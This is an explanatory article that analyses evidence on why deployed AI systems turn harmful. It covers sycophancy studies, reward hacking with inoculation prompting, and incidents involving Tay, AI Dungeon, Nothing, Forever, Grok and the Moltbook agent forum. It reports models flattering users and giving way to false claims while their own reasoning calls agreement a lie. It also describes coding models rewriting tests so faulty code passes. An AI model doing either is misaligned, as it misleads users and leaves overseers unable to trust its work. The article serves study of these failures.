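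OpenAI is explaining its own mistake here, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish sycophancy rates for the two versions or a comparison with and without the new signal. The thumbs-up ratings are a plausible cause, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change they produced.

### Sycophancy in later models

Newer OpenAI models seem to flatter less. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored 20-turn conversations for sycophancy, defined mainly as overt praise. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 out of 3 through OpenAI's developer interface, and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, GPT-5's system card describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. That signal may have contributed to the lower score, though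 the two models differ in many other ways.

Sycophancy also includes siding with the user in a conflict. Klem and Peters gave four models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, each conflict appeared twice, once from each side, and a model counted as sycophantic if it told both people that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface and 43% in the consumer app. Some of this could be leniency rather than sycophancy, because a model that never blamed anyone would score 100% even if it were just as lenient when a bystander told the story.

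For the other models and measures, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interface. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which would raise a rate of 50% to 88%. Consumer apps often add instructions, memory and safety mechanisms to a model. This extra steering probably accounts for much of the gap, though some of it evidently increases sycophancy and some reduces it. Most published measurements use the developer interface, so they may understate the sycophancy the public sees.

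*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give way when a user keeps insisting. Another language model played a confident but mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions rested on a false premise and half on a stereotype. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the user's claim outright or, in a few cases, failed to state the correct position in its first answer.

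| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the answers, including its own. A human annotator agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 100.

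These are high rates for current models, but they don't show that the pressure works better the longer it lasts. A count of conversations in which a model has ever given way can only rise, like the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25. On false claims, GPT-5.6 Terra gave way in 25% of conversations within the first five turns. Of the conversations in which it had not yet given way at the start of each later block of five turns, it gave way in 27%, 15%, 11% and 17%. The risk did not build up, although the remaining conversations may have been about the claims that were easiest to defend.

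Models often abandoned a correct answer that was still present in their reasoning. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, this happened in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, while its reasoning described agreement as a lie. Training that rewards agreement could produce this pattern, because it changes a model's answers without removing what the model has learned.

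A comparison with a base model could show whether post-training causes the problem, and Tang and colleagues included three versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. On stereotypes, the base model endorsed the user's claim in 8% of conversations, compared with 44% for the version trained to follow instructions and 62% for the version trained to reason. The researchers warn that the base model's answers were repetitive and hardly engaged with the user. Its lower rate therefore doesn't show that it was better at resisting the user's arguments, which weakens the evidence against post-training.

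### When gaming a reward spreads

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better answers. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. The copied summaries are a mild example, and a coding model that rewrites the tests so its faulty program passes would be a more serious one.

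A model that learns to cheat on one task could also start misbehaving elsewhere, as GPT-4o did after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the bad examples, because a model that happens to find a way to cheat generates them itself and is rewarded for them. If training on cheating strengthens a dishonest character in the model, as the leading explanation of emergent misalignment suggests, the effects could appear in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

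The same explanation suggests a remedy, since training on insecure code did not make models malicious when the code was framed as educational. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by requesting or permitting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving that wording out when people use the model. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites work by Tan and colleagues in which the method prevented emergent misalignment, and work by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

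Anthropic reports in its post that developers may struggle to pick an effective inoculation prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Fixing the tests that a model can cheat is safer where possible, because inoculation mainly addresses what else the model learns from cheating.

### Missing steering or the wrong target

All of these models were being deliberately steered when their behaviour got worse, even if a further signal might have prevented the harm. El and Zou's prompts asked for faithful texts, but no part of the reward depended on faithfulness. OpenAI had a signal that restrained sycophancy but let other signals outweigh it.

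The formula for the KL penalty helps to decide between these descriptions. Suppose a false claim raises the audience's score by g and a fact-checker subtracts c. Training then multiplies the odds of a false claim by

e^((g − c)/β)

Without the audience's reward, g is zero, and the rate stays where it started even if there is no fact-checker. With the reward, c must be at least as large as g to bring the rate back to its starting level. Rewarding the model for pleasing people created the need for a second signal, so the problem is better described as steering toward the wrong target than as a lack of steering. The starting rate may be too high for some uses, but that is a separate problem that existed before anyone trained the model to please.

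This distinction offers little reassurance to a company that depends on sales, votes or clicks, because it has good reason to reward appeal. Harmful content that is rare before training can become common if it appeals to enough people. Truthfulness is also harder to score than popularity, because users give a thumbs-up immediately and for free, while someone has to check whether a claim is true.

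## Open-ended systems run in public

People who think that AI becomes harmful when nothing steers it usually point to public chatbot failures, such as Microsoft's Tay or Grok's praise of Hitler. These chatbots had real users, which most laboratory tests lack, but nobody ran a control, and several possible causes were present at once. Much of the evidence also comes from the operators, who had reputations to protect.

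### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the style of a young American, on Twitter. Within hours it was posting racist and political abuse. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to make Tay respond inappropriately.

The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) reports that users could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay, and it would post the accompanying message. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, called the failure to foresee this a "critical oversight". A tweet copied this way isn't evidence of what the model would have written by itself.

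Copying doesn't explain everything, because eWeek reports that Tay went on to generate abuse of its own. The likely reason, according to the Harvard student post *TayTweets with Trolls*, is that Tay's conversational model learned from users' replies. If so, abusive users were supplying training data, and by the matching argument, we would expect the model to become more abusive. Tay may therefore have drifted, but toward what people were teaching it. User input was the cause, and Microsoft had built a system that copied and learned from that input without adequate checks. We would need to know how many of the offensive tweets were copies to tell whether copying or learning mattered more.

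### AI Dungeon

The Utah startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure, in December 2019. Players typed what their character did or said, and a language model from OpenAI wrote what happened next (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). In 2020 Latitude got early access to the more powerful GPT-3. Some players used the game to generate sexual stories involving children.

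On 26 April 2021, after OpenAI raised concerns, Latitude began testing a filter against such stories. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the company hadn't told players, who started getting an error message on some of their sexual stories. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude blames a change in OpenAI's content policy that left little time to respond, and admits that the rushed filter also blocked many harmless stories. Latitude still allowed violence, vulgarity and sexual content between consenting adults, according to ActuIA.

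The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* attributes the affair to players who "manipulated" the game. That fairly describes people who asked for such scenes, since a model that continues a sexual scene is only following its prompt. But the game may also have brought sex into innocent adventures, and Simonite's article, which the database reproduces, contains a few hints of this. A veteran player said that the game became more creative with explicit themes after the GPT-3 upgrade, and players could delete unwanted suggestions from a story. For a time, Latitude experimented with a filter that changed "rape" to "respect". The company declined to say how many adventures contained sexual content.

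The explicit content may also have come from the stories Latitude used to fine-tune the game's model. If many of them had explicit scenes, the model could have imitated those scenes even when a player typed nothing suggestive, but it is unclear how much explicit material the stories contained. Researchers could measure the model's contribution by starting several thousand adventures with neutral actions and counting how often the game mentioned sex first. On the available evidence, user input was the main cause, and Latitude had no effective filter against it until the controversy was well under way.

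### Nothing, Forever

*Nothing, Forever* was an animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that Mismatch Media streamed on Twitch around the clock from December 2022. GPT-3 wrote the dialogue, including stand-up routines for Larry, the Jerry Seinfeld character. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitch suspends AI-generated Seinfeld parody over transphobic jokes* gives a typical joke, that a bear with no teeth is a gummy bear.

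In February 2023, Larry said he was thinking of doing a bit about how being transgender is a mental illness. He suggested further material insulting liberals and transgender people, and complained that nobody was laughing. Twitch suspended the channel for at least 14 days, according to The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023).

The show normally used Davinci, a version of GPT-3. When Davinci had an outage, the team switched to Curie, a less sophisticated version, and the offensive routine followed. Skyler Hartle, a co-founder of Mismatch Media, gave Kotaku two explanations for why no filter stopped it. One was that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but failed with Curie. The other was that the team had mistakenly believed it was using the tools correctly. Engadget's *The AI Seinfeld show 'Nothing, Forever' is back on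 Twitch* reports that the team wrongly thought moderation was still active after the switch.

How we judge the models depends on whether the filter worked before the switch. If it did, it may have been blocking similar jokes from Davinci for weeks, so Curie wasn't necessarily worse. If it never worked, about seven weeks of Davinci's output reached the public without a comparable scandal, which suggests that Davinci rarely produced offensive jokes.

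Even a low rate of offensive output becomes visible on a stream that never stops. Suppose that Larry performed 24 routines a day and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being offensive. Over 50 days, the chance of at least one offensive routine would be 70%. The incident could therefore have happened without the output steadily getting worse, and none of the reports describes such a decline.

Nobody in the audience had asked for this routine, so it is better evidence of a harmful default than Tay's tweets are. The joke was part of the model's ordinary output, and it aired because the filter was missing. However, the show's format called for stand-up comedy, and human comedians have written plenty of jokes at the expense of minorities. In the version Engadget quotes, Larry ends by saying he will stop because no one is laughing, so the text also reads as an imitation of a comedian failing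 on stage.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to CBS News, it answered a user's question by naming Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, reports that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour.

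xAI published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed in force for 16 hours. The company experimented with the instructions to find the harmful ones and blamed three lines:

- The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
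- The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its reply.
- The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The second line in effect instructed Grok to do the echoing that Du and colleagues had found in a base model.

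The restored lines can't account for all of Grok's harmful output. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok wrote on 5 July, two days before the faulty update, that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. A separate instruction may have contributed to that reply. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the same weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". The company removed this line on 8 July. But Senator Hickenlooper's office cites an earlier comment, from May, in which Grok expressed scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust.

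Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation-model level (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Czopek (*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025) likewise concludes that both the instructions and the training material probably played a role.

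These explanations are compatible, because an instruction can only bring out what a model is able to write. The instructions seem more likely to be the immediate cause, since the worst posts came within hours of the update. xAI has not shown how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line of the instructions, so outsiders can't check how much each line mattered.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of Grok's usual behaviour from a larger dataset, about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. The Detoxify classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. The researchers read the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. Users had typically given it a character to play or sworn at it first. One user asked it to translate a message of condolence in the style of the rapper Snoop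 Dogg, with curse words added.

That is a low rate for a chatbot that people often bring into political arguments, but it probably understates the problem. The classifier recorded no identity attacks, although the period includes the Hitler posts. Migliarini and colleagues sampled less heavily in July and could not collect posts that X had already removed. A toxicity classifier would also tend to miss a politely worded reply like the one about Hollywood. The dataset therefore represents Grok's output in ordinary weeks better than during the July episode.

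The main cause in July was an instruction, and user input determined which threads turned hateful. It is unknown how readily the same model would have produced such posts under neutral instructions.

### What the agents on Moltbook wrote

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. It opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes each agent at regular intervals to follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. Within days of the forum's opening, agents seemed to be founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity.

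Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, made the largest of the toxicity measurements, labelling about 2.5 million posts and comments.

| Label | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral discussion | 39.2% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 33.3% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Love-bombing, appeals to fear, anti-human rhetoric | 17.3% |
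| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

The last three labels add up to 27.6%, but the method probably inflates the figure. Two experts labelled 44,376 posts. A program converted these into vectors representing their meaning and found 20 typical points for each label. Every other text then received the label of the nearest point. Such vectors capture a text's subject as well as its tone, so a calm warning about scams may have a vector close to that of a scam. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a separate finding that 28.7% of Moltbook's content touched on safety-related themes. The method also gave each label 20 points however rare it was, which would tend to assign too many texts to rare labels. It labelled only 0.22% of political posts and comments as safe, which is hard to believe of any forum.

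Zerhoudi and colleagues stress that ten accounts produced 20.5% of the material under the three harmful labels. Yet removing everything those accounts wrote would lower the overall share under those labels only from 27.6% to about 25%, and the average account's share was 28.7%. Either agents of all kinds often wrote manipulatively or the labels are too broad. Other studies give mixed evidence on which is more likely. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found mostly agreeable and neutral sentiment. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite both Manik and Wang, who found that toxic replies were rare, and Riegler and Gautam, who reported widespread anti-human sentiment.

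### How much people directed Moltbook

People had some control over the agents on Moltbook. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February and had weak checks on who was posting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all of those agents. A flaw in the site also let people post directly under an agent's name.

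Li tried to separate human direction from automatic posting by looking at the gaps between an account's posts. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent that posts on a fixed schedule has a CoV near zero. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this definition, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

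But irregular timing is weak evidence of human influence. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts at random only a tenth of the time, its CoV is √0.9, or about 0.95. Moltbook was also offline for 44 hours at the start of February. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have a CoV of 1.45, so unless Li excluded the outage, a fully automatic agent could count as human-influenced.

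Li uses the same outage to check the method, because agents needed new login credentials afterwards. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li later attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to automatic agents returning before human operators did. Li also found no significant link between timing and promotional or similar content. The 54.8% is therefore a rough guess, although the evidence from Wiz makes substantial human involvement very likely.

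The content of the posts is more informative about harm. Li traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Posts hostile to humanity were rare, making up 0.43% of the total before the outage and 0.06% after it. Li takes the fall as a sign that people had been driving these posts. This doesn't follow, because use of the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%.

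Rare posts can still dominate the public's impression of a site. Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by the end of January, and 0.43% of those is about 185 a day, which is more than enough for a steady supply of alarming screenshots. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or were of posts that had never existed.

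### What changed when Moltbook's instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after each change. When Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, such posts there fell by 83%. Their share fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because total posting dropped too, and it later rose above 50%. Around 1 March, new instructions told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

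The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through all the changes, and the researchers attribute these traits to the underlying models. They found outright conflict in only 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts. In 64.6%, the comment had no argumentative connection to the post. The most common subject was the agents' own identity, memory and consciousness, which is also a common subject in laboratory self-play between chatbots.

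Much of the spam and scamming on Moltbook thus came from instructions and from the people behind the accounts. Bland agreement looks most like the models' default. These models were post-trained and often had a personality file from their owner, so their behavior can't show what base models would do in the same forum.

### How selection makes a feed sensational

The screenshots from Moltbook are an example of selection, which can make AI output look extreme without changing the model. Sensational AI images and videos can spread in the same way. A person makes many versions and posts the most striking one. The platform then shows more people the posts that hold attention, and some platforms share advertising revenue with their creators.

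Suppose that 1% of a video generator's output is sensational. Someone who makes 20 videos and posts the most sensational one will post a sensational video with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If the platform shows sensational videos to ten times as many people as other videos, their share of all views is

(0.18 × 10) / (0.18 × 10 + 0.82) = 69%

More than two-thirds of what viewers see is sensational, even though the generator's default hasn't changed. Payment can raise that share further by changing what people request. If creators write prompts that produce sensational videos 10% of the time, the same calculation puts such videos at 88% of posts and 99% of views. None of this alters the model, as training on audience approval would, but it could affect a later model that learns from popular posts.

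Measurements from social media support parts of this account. Attention can be concentrated, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of Moltbook's posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's replies on X with human replies in the same threads and found that Grok's received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. They suggest that Grok's neutral tone may be partly responsible, because posts that arouse strong emotions spread more widely. If they are right, a person who wants an audience has a reason to ask a model for a tone other than its default.

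Selection doesn't always favour harmful content, however. Li found that posts following Moltbook's own suggestions, such as describing how an agent had helped its human, received 4.9 times as many upvotes as other posts and were much less likely to be promotional. The ten accounts with the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, which Zerhoudi and colleagues present as a reward for bad behaviour. But agents hardly ever downvoted anything, and the study's figures imply about 0.3 upvotes per post or comment for those accounts, compared with about 0.9 for accounts in general. Comments seldom receive votes, which may explain part of that gap, but the figures don't suggest that agents preferred harmful posts.

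All of these figures concern text, so they make the mechanism plausible for images and video but don't measure it there. A proper study would measure the sensational share of what one generator makes from neutral prompts, of the output people post, and of the output viewers see.

In this example, cutting the generator's own rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the sensational share of views from 69% to about 17%. Removing only the platform's tenfold promotion would reduce it to 18%. Lowering the generator's rate would work less well against creators who ask for sensational videos, because a model that rarely produces them from neutral prompts can still produce them on request.
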